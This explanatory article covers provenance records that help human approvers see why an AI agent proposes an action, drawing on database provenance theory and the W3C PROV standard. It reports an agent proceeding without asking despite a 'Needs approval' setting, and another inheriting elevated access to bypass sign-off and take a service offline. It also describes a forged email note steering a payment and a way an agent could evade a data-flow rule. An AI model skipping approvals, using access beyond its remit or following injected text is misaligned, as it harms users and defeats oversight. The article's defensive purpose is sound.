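# Tracing why an AI agent proposes an action: provenance for human approvers

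## The approver's problem and what provenance means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools and reading their results. Agents now edit files, run commands, send email and make payments. Some of these actions can cause damage or are hard to undo, so many agent products pause before them and ask a person, the approver, for permission. The approver receives a proposed action, which is a tool call and its arguments (the values the tool will act on) that the agent has chosen but the software has not yet executed.

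Provenance is a record of where something came from and how it came about, including how the recorded items relate to each other. The term has long been used in databases and scientific computing, where a researcher who doubts a figure may want to trace it back to the source data. For an agent, the hope is that an approver could similarly trace a proposed payment or deletion back to the text that led to it. This is harder with a language model than with a database, because no rule written in advance connects the model's input to its output.

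### How an agent arrives at a proposed action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, works. Ordinary software called the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

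A model's context is all the text it reads when choosing its next step, and the user has typed very little of it. In Codex, the context opens with a system message, tool definitions and standing instructions. Next come a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run) with guidance on when to ask for permission, further instructions gathered from several places, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model's reasoning, tool calls and their outputs accumulate after that during the run. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data. A sentence in an email the agent has opened can therefore steer its next step, much as the user's request does.

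A user asks an agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Arden, to the account on file. The agent opens the invoice email, which shows a total of 4,180 dollars and includes a note giving account C as the "new" bank details. It then opens the supplier record, which lists account B. The agent proposes to pay 4,180 dollars to account C. Arden may have changed banks, or somebody may have forged the note.

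### What the approver sees

How much of this reaches the approver depends on the approval prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent runs. The barest prompts read "Allow this action?" and give no detail. Many show the raw command or tool call. Others add an explanation of the risk, a preview of the changes to a file, an outline of the whole plan, or a summary that the user can expand. The most informative prompts are for file edits and plans, but most prompts in daily use are for single commands, and these mostly show the raw command on one line.

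For the Arden payment, such a line would show the name of the payment tool, the amount and the number of account C. The supplier and the amount are right, so nothing looks wrong unless the approver knows Arden's account number. An explanation of the risk might add that payments are hard to reverse, but that is true of a correct payment too. Wang and colleagues list no display type for showing where the arguments came from, and none of the 21 systems lets users label data sources as trusted or untrusted.

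Published guidance does not close this gap. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, client software should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the tool's inputs. Those inputs are only the arguments of the call, so a prompt containing "4,180" and "account C" would meet this guidance without showing the material behind the choice. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that pauses at the tool call and sends the user a "contextual rationale" as well as the tool's name and proposed arguments. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific workflows in which the agent presents a proposed action and waits for a yes or no, while read-only actions go ahead without a prompt. Skipping those prompts is a sensible way to save time, but under the same rule the approver of the Arden payment would not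 see either document when the agent opened it, and would first learn of the case when asked to approve the payment.

Some actions never reach an approver. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. But the Claude chatbot sometimes went ahead without asking even when a permission was set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and, when the researchers asked why, replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

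People who do get prompts read them unevenly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some look at only one part, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Two thirds (67.3%) are less willing to grant a request that does not fit the task, but judging fit requires knowing the reason for the request, and the prompt may reveal little about it. One interviewee described asking an agent "why do you want to delete this?" In the survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed, though a list of what it accessed would not by itself answer the interviewee's question.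 These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, so they are better evidence of what practitioners want than of what they do.

### Origin, influence and justification

An approver who asks "why account C?" could mean at least three things.

One question is where each value came from. The amount came from the invoice total and the account number from the note, both in the same email. A record that tracks whole documents would give "invoice email" as the source of both and hide the difference. How finely to record a run is a design choice with tradeoffs. A busy approver may also take the true statement "This account number comes from Arden's invoice email" as a reason to pay.

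Another question is which inputs influenced the decision. Researchers can test this by removing one input at a time and measuring how the probability of the output changes, a method they call leave-one-out. Suppose the agent would have proposed account B without the note, but would still have proposed account C without the supplier record. Then the note changed the choice of account and the supplier record did not, although the agent read both. An input can also influence an action without being the origin of its details. The user's request supplied neither the amount nor the account number, but without it there would have been no payment to approve.

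The approver may also be asking whether the inputs justify the action. The user asked for payment to the account on file, and the supplier record lists account B. Together, the request and the record are reasons not to pay account C, even though the record had no effect on what the agent proposed. The note had the decisive effect on the proposal, but it does not justify paying account C and is at most a reason to telephone Arden.

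An approver who knows where a proposed action originated, or even what influenced it, can still make the wrong decision if they treat that knowledge as showing whether the action is justified.

### Relations between inputs and actions

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, defines these distinctions more exactly. It represents an agent run as a graph. Some nodes are items with content, such as an email, a tool's output or an argument the model has written. Others are steps, such as a tool call. Nine types of relation connect the nodes, and five of these matter most for the Arden payment. The last column gives the kinds of evidence that can establish each relation.

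| Relation | When it holds | In the Arden run | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied the item to the step | The payment step received the request, the email and the supplier record | Logged |
| Derive | The content is a transformation of the source's content, for example a copy, extract or summary | 4,180 derives from the invoice total, account C from the note | Inferred or declared |
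| Depend-on | With the item absent or different, the step would have had other arguments or behaved differently | The payment step depends on the note | Inferred |
| Trigger | The item or an earlier step caused the step to happen at all | The user's request triggered a payment | Logged or inferred |
| Support | Taken as given, the item's content provides enough warrant for a claim, or for the precondition of a step | The supplier record supports the claim that B is the account on file | Inferred or declared |

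Derive describes origin, Depend-on and Trigger describe influence, and Support describes justification. The survey separates them because each needs a different test. A third party can judge support by comparing the contents of two items, without knowing anything about the run. To judge dependence, someone has to change the input and run the step again, or track the flow of information through the step. The survey treats it as common for a tool output to influence a decision without justifying it, in which case the output passes the test for dependence but fails the test for support.

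Whether the note supports the Arden payment depends on how the payment's precondition is worded. A step has no content of its own, so the evidence must support its precondition, the proposition that has to be true for the step to be justified. The note doesn't support "C is the account on file for Arden", but it does support the looser "C is an account that belongs to Arden", because the test takes the note's content as given. The survey therefore requires whoever judges support to state the precondition first and to fix in advance how much warrant is enough. A separate relation, Invalidate, accounts for authority. A later item can make an earlier claim unusable only if it is at least as authoritative as what the claim rests on. An emailed note would normally not meet that condition against a company's own supplier record.

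### Why a reading log overstates influence

Use is the easiest relation to record, because the harness can log exactly what it sent to the model. But recording an input this way does not imply that it influenced the action. As Wang and colleagues put it, a step may "consume ten artifacts and depend on one". For the Arden payment, a complete log would list the system message, the tool definitions, the request, the email and the supplier record, but it would not mark the note as the item that determined the account.

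The loop's design widens the gap as a run goes on. In the loop Bolin describes, each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, which saves computation. Every item that enters the context therefore counts as used by every later step. At the 200th tool call, an accurate log would show that the model had received the outputs of all 199 earlier calls.

The order of events doesn't reliably show where a value came from either. The agent opened the supplier record just before it proposed the payment, and someone reading the log might well conclude that the account number came from that record. For this reason, the survey excludes "comes after" from its relations and uses timestamps to record order.

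Some influences can also be hard to see in a log. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted. If this happened after the agent read the email but before the payment, the payment step would have used the shorter list instead of the email itself. The approver would then be unable to fully read the item that links the note to account C.

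### Logged, inferred and declared links

The links in a provenance record are not equally reliable, because the relations need different tests. The survey divides links by how they are created. Logged links are those the software writes as the agent runs, and anyone can reproduce them from the log alone. (The survey calls these links "instrumented" and uses "logged" for a record without protection against later tampering.) Inferred links are those a person or a model assigns afterwards, for example by rerunning a step with one input removed. Declared links are those the agent asserts, such as a citation or a stated reason.

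All three kinds of link could appear on one approval screen for the Arden payment. A logged link would show that the payment step received the email and the supplier record. An inferred link would indicate that the account number would have been different without the note, and it is only as good as the test behind it. If the agent adds "paying Arden at its current account", that is a declared link. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an item it never mentions. The same caution applies to the model's written reasoning, which is text the model produced and not an observation of the computation behind the action. It would also apply to rationales like those *SemaClaw* includes in its approval requests, if the model writes them.

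More detailed logging does not turn one kind of link into another. Dependence on an input is always inferred, and software cannot observe support at any level of detail. The survey's advice to builders of auditable agents is therefore to keep the log at the level of steps and spend the money on replaying runs and on a procedure for judging support. Without replay, the record can help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it cannot establish that removing a given input would have changed the action.

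This vocabulary is a proposal, not yet a standard. The paper draws on 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points. There was no second independent coder, and 17 of the works had not been peer reviewed. For each relation, though, the paper does show at least one existing system or benchmark that uses the distinction.

### How often provenance is unclear

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of provenance failures. It sorts 695 publicly documented incidents from two repositories of AI failures into 12 types. One type, "unclear provenance", covers cases in which people could not tell where information came from, whether a system had generated or retrieved it, or whether a human had checked it. It appeared in 224 of the 695 incidents, or 32%. Only one type was more common, in which the agent went beyond what the user understood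 they had delegated (261 incidents).

The 32% is a share of publicly reported failures, so it does not show how often provenance is unclear in agent actions or approvals. According to the paper, the count does not measure how common each type of failure is in use. One incident can also belong to several types. Most of the 224 incidents have little to do with approval. In one, ChatGPT produced whole articles, with bylines, that the *Guardian* had never published. In another, Amazon listed products in the name of independent retailers without their knowledge.

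When the 224 incidents are split by autonomy, 184 come from the 453 in which a person took part in each contribution the system made, and the other 40 come from the 242 in which the agent took the lead. Under the coding rules, this second group includes incidents in which a person only approved what the agent proposed, delegated the task or watched. The incidents closest to the Arden payment should therefore be among those 40, but we can't tell how many there are because neither repository records whether an approval checkpoint existed.

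The same incidents show that a checkpoint can fail for reasons unrelated to what the approver is shown. An agent can skip the checkpoint, the one operation that matters can lack one, or approvers can come to accept everything. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

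## What database provenance records and what it assumes

The most exact definitions of provenance come from database research. A database holds tables of rows, and a query is a short program, usually written in SQL, that selects rows and combines them into a new table. This section starts with a version of the Arden payment that comes from a query, because software can trace that result exactly. It then covers how much of the method still works when a language model replaces the query.

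*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the location from which the query took a value. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added what is now called how-provenance, which records how the query combined the source rows. The definitions below follow *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey that compares all three.

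### The Arden payment as a query

Suppose the company keeps its March invoices in one table and its suppliers in another. Arden sent the same invoice twice, by email and by post, and a clerk entered both copies.

| Invoice row | Supplier | Total | Arrived by |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | Arden | 4,180 | Email |
| i2 | Arden | 4,180 | Post |
| i3 | Bexley | 960 | Email |

| Supplier row | Supplier | Account |
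|---|---|---|
| s1 | Arden | B |
| s2 | Bexley | D |

The query joins the tables by pairing each invoice with the supplier row of the same name. It keeps the name and account from the supplier table and the total from the invoice table, then merges duplicate rows. The result has two rows: Arden, 4,180, account B; and Bexley, 960, account D. Account C can't appear, whatever the email contained, because the query takes account numbers only from the supplier table.

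Why-provenance is based on witnesses. A witness is any set of stored rows that is enough for the query to produce the result row. For the Arden payment, i1 and s1 together are a witness, and so are i2 and s1. Adding irrelevant rows to a witness gives another witness, so there are usually far too many to list. In this example, 12 of the 32 subsets of the five rows are witnesses. Why-provenance therefore keeps only a small collection, determined by the query's structure, and every other witness contains a member of it. For the Arden row, the collection is {{i1, s1}, {i2, s1}}. The row's lineage is the flat set {i1, i2, s1}, which doesn't show that either copy of the invoice would have been enough.

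Where-provenance traces each value in a result to the individual cells it was copied from. Account B came from the account cell of s1, and 4,180 came from the total cells of i1 and i2. A calculated figure, such as the total plus tax, would have no source cell because the query did not copy it from anywhere. The name "Arden" came from s1 because the query took names from the supplier table. If the programmer had taken them from the invoice table, the result would be identical for any data, but the name would come from i1 and i2. Cheney and colleagues show that all three kinds of provenance can differ between queries that always return the same rows.

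How-provenance is a polynomial, in which each symbol stands for a stored row. For the Arden payment it is

i1 · s1 + i2 · s1

The product i1 · s1 means that the query used both rows together, as in a join. The sum means that either of two derivations was enough. Merging duplicates produced the sum here, and a union of two tables would also produce one. The polynomial factors into s1 · (i1 + i2), which means "the supplier row and at least one of the invoice rows".

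A polynomial can distinguish results that have the same lineage. In an example from Green and colleagues, two result rows both draw on stored rows r and s, but one has the polynomial 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. The second polynomial describes three derivations, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s. If s turned out to be false, the row with 2s² + rs would lose all three derivations, while the other row would keep the two that use only r.

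### Putting values into the polynomial

The word "semiring" in the title of Green and colleagues' paper refers to the rules that the symbols obey. Each row carries a tag from a set with addition, multiplication, a zero and a one. Joins multiply tags, while unions and merged duplicates add them. Zero marks an absent row, and one is the neutral tag for a row that is present. Order does not matter in either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times zero is zero, but the rules do not require subtraction. The paper proves that the usual laws for rearranging such queries hold exactly when the tags obey these rules.

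Software can compute the polynomial once and then substitute different kinds of values. With whole numbers, setting every row to one gives 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2, the number of derivations. This is also the number of times the payment would appear if the query did not merge duplicates, and the company might then pay Arden twice. With true and false, the product becomes "and" and the sum becomes "or". If i1 is set to false because the email looks suspicious, the payment still follows from i2 and s1. Setting s1 to false removes the payment. Green and colleagues prove that these substitutions always give the same result as rerunning the query on the changed tables, so an approver could ask "what if this row is wrong?" without a rerun.

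### Causes and responsibility

Real lineages can be too long to read. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) give the example of someone who looks up the genres of Tim Burton's films and is surprised to find "Music" and "Musical" in the result. The two genres have a combined lineage of 137 rows. To help with this, they rank rows by how close each came to determining the result on its own.

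A row is a counterfactual cause if removing it alone removes the result. A row is an actual cause if the result survives the removal of some set of other rows, called a contingency set, but disappears when the row is removed too. The row's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. A row that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

In the Arden query, s1 is a counterfactual cause, so k = 0 and its responsibility is 1. Removing i1 alone changes nothing, because i2 still joins with s1, but once i2 is removed, the payment depends on i1. The smallest contingency set for i1 is therefore {i2}, so k = 1 and i1's responsibility is 1/2. Likewise, i2 has responsibility 1/2. The two Bexley rows have responsibility 0.

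Now suppose that two offices keep separate supplier tables, that each received one copy of the invoice, and that the query joins each invoice only with its own office's table. The second office's row for Arden is s3. The polynomial becomes i1 · s1 + i2 · s3, and the two derivations are independent. Removing any single row leaves the other derivation intact, so in a leave-one-out test all four rows would wrongly appear irrelevant. Each row's responsibility, however, is 1/2. Removing either i2 or s3 makes i1 decisive, so k = 1 for i1, and the same reasoning applies to the other three rows. With three independent derivations, each row in them would have responsibility 1/3. The same problem could arise if an agent had read the forged bank details in two separate emails, since removing only one of them might make no difference.

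Responsibility scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of the credit. Meliou and colleagues took the measure from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame*, which applies it to an election won by 11 votes to 0. Each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to change sides before that voter's own vote became decisive, and the 11 scores add up to nearly two. Shapley values, another way of scoring inputs, do divide a fixed total.

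The scores also depend on which rows the user is willing to question. Meliou and colleagues let the user declare some rows fixed, and a fixed row can't be in a contingency set. If an approver has checked the posted invoice and declares i2 fixed, i1 is no longer a cause, because the payment would go ahead without it. In the film example, if the user treats film and director rows as the possible causes, Tim Burton's one musical, *Sweeney Todd*, ties with three directors named Burton for the highest responsibility, 1/3. The ranking therefore exposes a flaw in the query, which matched only on surname.

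The same method can explain why a result is missing. The Arden query returned no payment to account C, and one cause is that no supplier row lists C for Arden. The agent's approver has a similar question, "why not account B?", but the database method can answer such questions only because the query specifies what would have produced the missing row. For queries built from joins and selections, software can find all the causes quickly, but computing responsibility is NP-hard for some of these queries, so no known method stays fast as the database grows.

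### When a record of steps shows causes

Agent traces, like the logs of scientific workflows, record a graph of steps and the items each step used and produced. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, asked what readers can infer about cause and effect from such a graph. The paper uses the Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of the W3C PROV standard. The model's draft described its links as causal without defining "causal" mathematically. Cheney found that a graph can serve as a causal model provided the reader knows the function each step computes, meaning the output it would give for any input.

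How much a reader can learn from a graph depends on how closely it matches the real process. A pointwise match reproduces the values of the run that took place. A local match also predicts how that run would have changed if someone had altered an intermediate value. A global match predicts the process for every input. For example, suppose a program computes Y = X + 1 and then Z = 2Y. If X is 3, a record of "Y is 4, Z is 8" is a perfect pointwise match, but a reader would also need the formula for Z to work out that setting Y to 10 would have made Z 20.

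An ordinary agent log is only a pointwise match, because it doesn't record what the model would have chosen if the email had lacked the note. A builder could store the context with the exact model, and the graph would amount to the instruction "apply this model", which is correct for any input. Cheney points out that such a description may not help when the function is a large, opaque program.

Cheney also explains that, in a graph that is a proper causal model, following the links backwards from a result finds every actual cause but may also find many items that were not causes. In the agent's Arden run, this method would include the supplier record. Picking out the actual causes is NP-hard even when every value is either true or false, and Cheney concludes that simple link-following rules cannot do it in general.

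### What changes with a language model

Buneman, Khanna and Tan describe their approach as syntactic because it works from the text of the query. The plus and the dot in a polynomial come from operators that a programmer wrote. A language model's step has no such text. Researchers can inspect the arithmetic of a model whose weights are public, but they cannot in general extract a rule from it such as "take the account from the supplier record". Nobody can therefore write the polynomial for the agent's choice of account C, and there is no copy operation from which to derive where-provenance. The characters of account C appear in the note and again in the tool call, which is good evidence of copying, but the link is still inferred.

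The database definitions also work best for monotone queries, in which adding rows never removes a result. For these queries, a few small witnesses are an adequate summary because every larger set that contains one is also a witness. The Arden agent is not monotone, since adding the note to its context replaces the proposal to pay account B with one to pay account C. Non-monotone queries are difficult for databases too. Summers and Wu (2026) note in *Data Flow Control* that provenance polynomials have no universally accepted form for operations such as difference, which returns the rows of one table that are absent from another.

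Another difference is that a query returns the same rows each time it runs on the same tables, whereas a model can produce different tool calls from the same context. The question is therefore how often the payment would still appear, rather than whether it would.

Some of the definitions do apply to agents. Glavic (2024), in the lecture *Provenance Models*, separates white-box models of provenance, which require knowledge of the computation, from black-box models, which require only feeding in inputs and observing outputs. Witnesses, counterfactual causes and actual causes belong to the black-box group, so in principle anyone can test for them by rerunning an agent's step with some of the context removed. The same tests also determine responsibility. But a complete search over n items requires 2ⁿ runs, which is 32 for five items and more than 10⁶⁰ for the outputs of 200 tool calls. Glavic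 calls the approach impractical for this reason.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, found a cheaper way to apply the witness idea to language models. They define an answer's provenance as a set of sentences from the source text that leads the same model to an equivalent answer when it reads only those sentences. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In the paper's motivating example, journalists extract officers' names from 1.5 million pages of police use-of-force records and often check the model's answers by hand. Removing sentences one at a time would cost over 100 times as much as answering the original question and take more than two hours on texts of about 9,000 tokens. Their system, BLIP, first finds a small set that gives an equivalent answer and then trims it, for about the cost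 of answering the original question.

Lin and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking three models to name the sentences behind their own answers. Those sentences reproduced the answer in only 65%, 74% and 53% of cases, whereas BLIP's always do, because the system tests them before returning them. The experiments also suggest that assuming monotonicity is a smaller problem in practice than in theory. By the stricter of the paper's two definitions, 88% to 94% of tasks were monotone, depending on the model. But these tasks were questions about documents, and the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash) are now old. An agent that chooses between a supplier record and an email that contradicts it is doing something closer to the tasks that weren't monotone.

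A more serious drawback for an approver is that a minimal witness contains only what was enough to produce the action, which rarely includes evidence against it. In the Arden run, the request and the email are enough to reproduce the payment to account C. The approver would therefore see a request, an invoice and bank details that fit together. The supplier record, the only item that contradicts them, would be missing because it had no effect on the model.

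A system designer can handle a model's step in a few ways. One is to treat the step as opaque and assume that everything in the context may have influenced the output, a rule known as conservative propagation. Another is to change the inputs and run the step again, as BLIP does. A third is to have the model write a query or script that makes the decision instead, since people can read the code and software can trace its operations.

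### Where exact provenance is still possible

Much of what an agent does happens outside the model, in ordinary software tools. The table shows how much of each part of a run exact provenance covers.

| Part of the run | What software can trace exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | Source rows, source cells and how the query combined them | Why the agent wrote this query, and where any constants in it came from |
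| Script | The values that pass through each operation, if the software records them | Steps in libraries or outside services that nobody instrumented |
| File copy | The source file, for the whole content | Why the agent chose that file |
| Model's choice of a tool call | The context that the model received | Which parts of the context mattered |

Working provenance tools exist for SQL. ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, can label each value in a result with its source table, row and column, according to its *Where-Provenance* page. The feature is off by default because it slows down every query. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper on storing agent traces, mentions other systems with different tradeoffs. Smoke builds the recording into the database's own operators to keep the overhead low, while GProM records nothing in advance and rewrites the query to compute provenance when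 someone asks for it. The on-demand approach adds no overhead until then, but Cheney and colleagues warn that it fails if the source data is no longer available. This is a real risk when an agent edits the tables it reads from.

Scripts are harder to trace than SQL queries because a general programming language has many more operations. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) presents XProv, a system that builds provenance graphs for data science code in Python. One obstacle is that Python does not require programmers to declare data types. The paper also reports a test in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, traced data correctly through single functions but not from one function to the next. A newer model would probably do better, but its answer would still be an inferred link, whereas recording the script as it runs produces a logged one.

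Exact provenance can be used to enforce rules as well as to explain results to an approver. Summers and Wu's framework checks each row against written rules while the query runs, and blocks rows that break them. In their example, an agent prepares a tax report by copying receipts into a table of expenses. The query copies each item and its cost, and calls a prediction function to estimate what share was for business. One rule requires every expense to derive from a real receipt, which would stop the agent from adding an expense for a Porsche that nobody bought. Another caps the deductible share of a meal at 50%, whatever the function predicts. So even when a query calls a model, the rest of the query remains traceable, and rules can limit the effect of the model's output. The framework added almost no overhead on five database systems, whereas recording full provenance caused slowdowns of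 between 20% and 10,000 times.

A similar rule for Arden would require the account in every payment to come from the supplier table. If the agent typed account C directly into its query, the value would have no source cell, and the database would reject the row. But the agent could read the note, update Arden's row in the supplier table to account C, and then run the original join. The payment's where-provenance would correctly point to the account cell of s1, and the payment would pass. To catch this, the record has to include the update, the model's step that led to it, and the email behind that step. Summers and Wu's framework covers single queries, and they leave rules that span a whole agent run to future work.

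## Recording an agent run and choosing the level of detail

To connect a change in the supplier table with the email that led to it, the harness has to record the email, the model's step and the change in a form that other software can trace. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records in 2013, and several systems that record agent runs now use it.

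### The PROV vocabulary

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the past with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, an email or an account number, that has some fixed aspects. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, company, program or anything else that bears some responsibility, so the term is broader in PROV than in "AI agent".

An entity's fixed aspects matter when data changes. Arden's supplier row with account B is one entity. After an edit to account C, the row is a second entity, which PROV can mark as a revision of the first. If one entity covered both versions, nobody could tell which version the AI agent had read.

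Seven core relations connect the nodes. The AI agent calls the model three times in the Arden payment run. The first call leads it to open the invoice email, the second leads it to look up the supplier record, and the third produces the proposed payment.

| Relation | Meaning | In the Arden run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | Model call 3 used the request, the email and the supplier record |
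| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The proposed payment wasGeneratedBy model call 3 |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another generated | Model call 3 wasInformedBy the supplier lookup |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity is a transformation or update of another, or builds on it | Account C in the tool call wasDerivedFrom the note |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The email wasAttributedTo the sending address |
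| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | Model call 3 wasAssociatedWith the AI agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted with another's authority | The AI agent actedOnBehalfOf the user |

The harness has only the email's sending address, so attributing the email to Arden would assume that Arden sent it, which is what the approver needs to find out.

PROV's relation names are all in the past tense, and W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains that the arrows in diagrams point from the future to the past. A payment that nobody has approved yet must therefore appear as an entity, the tool call that the model wrote, rather than as an activity. If the approver agrees, the harness adds the payment itself as an activity that used this entity.

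The harness can write every row of the table during the run except the derivation. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the agent in the Arden run used the supplier record, but its proposed action does not derive from it. Derivation requires use followed by generation, but these are not sufficient, and the standard does not specify how to establish the rest.

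### PROV-AGENT

PROV has no terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. An AI agent is a subtype of PROV's agents, tool executions and model calls are activities, and prompts and responses are entities. Each model call links to a description of the model, with its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. When a tool relies on a model's response, a wasInformedBy link connects the tool execution and the model call. Ordinary tasks such as simulations are in the same graph, so a query can trace the path from a model's response to the data that a later simulation produced.

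The software extends Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, and needs two small changes to an agent's code. The programmer adds a one-line marker above each tool function, which makes Flowcept store the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. The programmer also wraps the object that sends prompts to the model, and the wrapper stores each prompt and response with the model's details. These records stream to a central service, which merges them into one database while the workflow is running.

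The use case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the coming layers, and a scoring routine rates those settings. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one error can affect many later decisions. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the team demonstrated its queries on a workflow that mimics the planned one.

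Users can trace a decision back to the first sensor data, or retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. They can look up the agent's options at a given layer, its choice and its reasoning. They can also follow a decision forward to the activities it influenced, or trace bad data backward and forward. For the Arden payment, the prompt query would return everything the model had read, including the note and the supplier record, but the approver would have to spot the conflict without help.

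The graph cannot fully answer two of these queries. The "reasoning" is text from the model's response, so it is a declared link. Following links backwards from a faulty decision can only narrow the search for a cause, for the reasons Cheney gave.

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) describes a system that uses PROV for a coding agent and also records approvals and refused actions, with the reason for each refusal. Median query times were 13 to 31 milliseconds, fast enough for an approval screen, but the graphs were small and came from one simple repair task. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested whether developers find the answers useful. The system's "why" query follows wasInformedBy links, but the software adds such a link from each action to the previous one, even if nothing passed between them. The query therefore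 returns a chronology, whereas W3C's definition of wasInformedBy requires that something passed between the two actions.

Another approach is to leave the agent's code unchanged. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs provenance from raw logs after the run. This suits agents that somebody else built, but the system has to infer the links and can't recover anything missing from the logs.

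### What the harness must capture

Some information is lost for good if the harness doesn't save it during the run.

| What to capture | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each model call | Leave-one-out tests and replay, because nobody can remove one input and rerun the step without having the others |
| Tool arguments and full results | Tracing a value to its source, because there is no text to match account C against |
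| Model version and settings | Replay, because a different outcome might come from a different model |
| Memory reads and writes, with the source of each entry | Tracing across sessions, because a note saved from last month's email looks like the agent's own knowledge |
| Messages between agents | Tracing past the agent that made the call to the one that passed on the account number |
| Text before and after each summary | Finding out which instruction a summary dropped |
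| Approvals, with times and the number of executions | Checking whether an approval covered this payment, and whether a retry used it twice |

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how well faults can be traced when parts of the record are missing. Their harness writes a record whenever text moves between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment, and whenever one agent delegates to another. They ran it on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a forged source in a tool result or a summary that dropped a user's constraint. With the full record, software traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step. That share fell to 48.3% without the links between pieces of text, to 65.0% without the fields for approvals and server state, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text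 before and after a rewrite. With only a log of tool calls, it was 16.7%.

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record and the faults, so 98.3% is not an estimate of the share of real failures such a record would explain. The drops are more informative because they show that each group of fields reveals faults that the other groups don't.

Saving the exact context is difficult because long conversations force the harness to shorten it. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the software that shortened the context kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Suppose a summary of the Arden request kept "pay the March invoice" but dropped "to the account on file". Someone who read only the summary would not see that account C conflicts with the request. The harness therefore has to keep the original text and link the summary to it.

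Even a complete copy of the prompt may not include everything that affects the model's output. Model servers often save intermediate calculations for text they have already processed in a KV cache. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a harness cancelled some steps but the server kept the cache. The leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A customer of a hosted model usually can't inspect the cache, so the harness can only record that this part of the state is unknown.

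Recording the model version raises a similar problem, because the harness can log which model it requested but can't verify which one the provider ran. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes SVIP, a protocol that uses a model's internal states to check that a particular model produced an output.

Tool results can be incomplete too. Suppose the agent runs a script to tidy the supplier table, and the script also changes Arden's account. The agent's log might show only the script's name and a message that it succeeded. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines the agent's log with the operating system's own observations of programs, files and network connections. It links a command to a program only if exactly one observed program fits, and otherwise leaves the link blank. It can still choose the wrong program if it failed to observe the right one. The monitoring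 also slows the run, with median increases in running time of 62% to 409% on three workloads.

Recording inside the harness adds much less overhead. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the median time to write a record was 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on its type, and the average record took up 524 bytes. A thousand records fill about half a megabyte because each contains a pointer to the text and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. The text itself needs more space, but the harness can store each piece once and refer to it from every later prompt. Screenshots are the main exception, and a thousand can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

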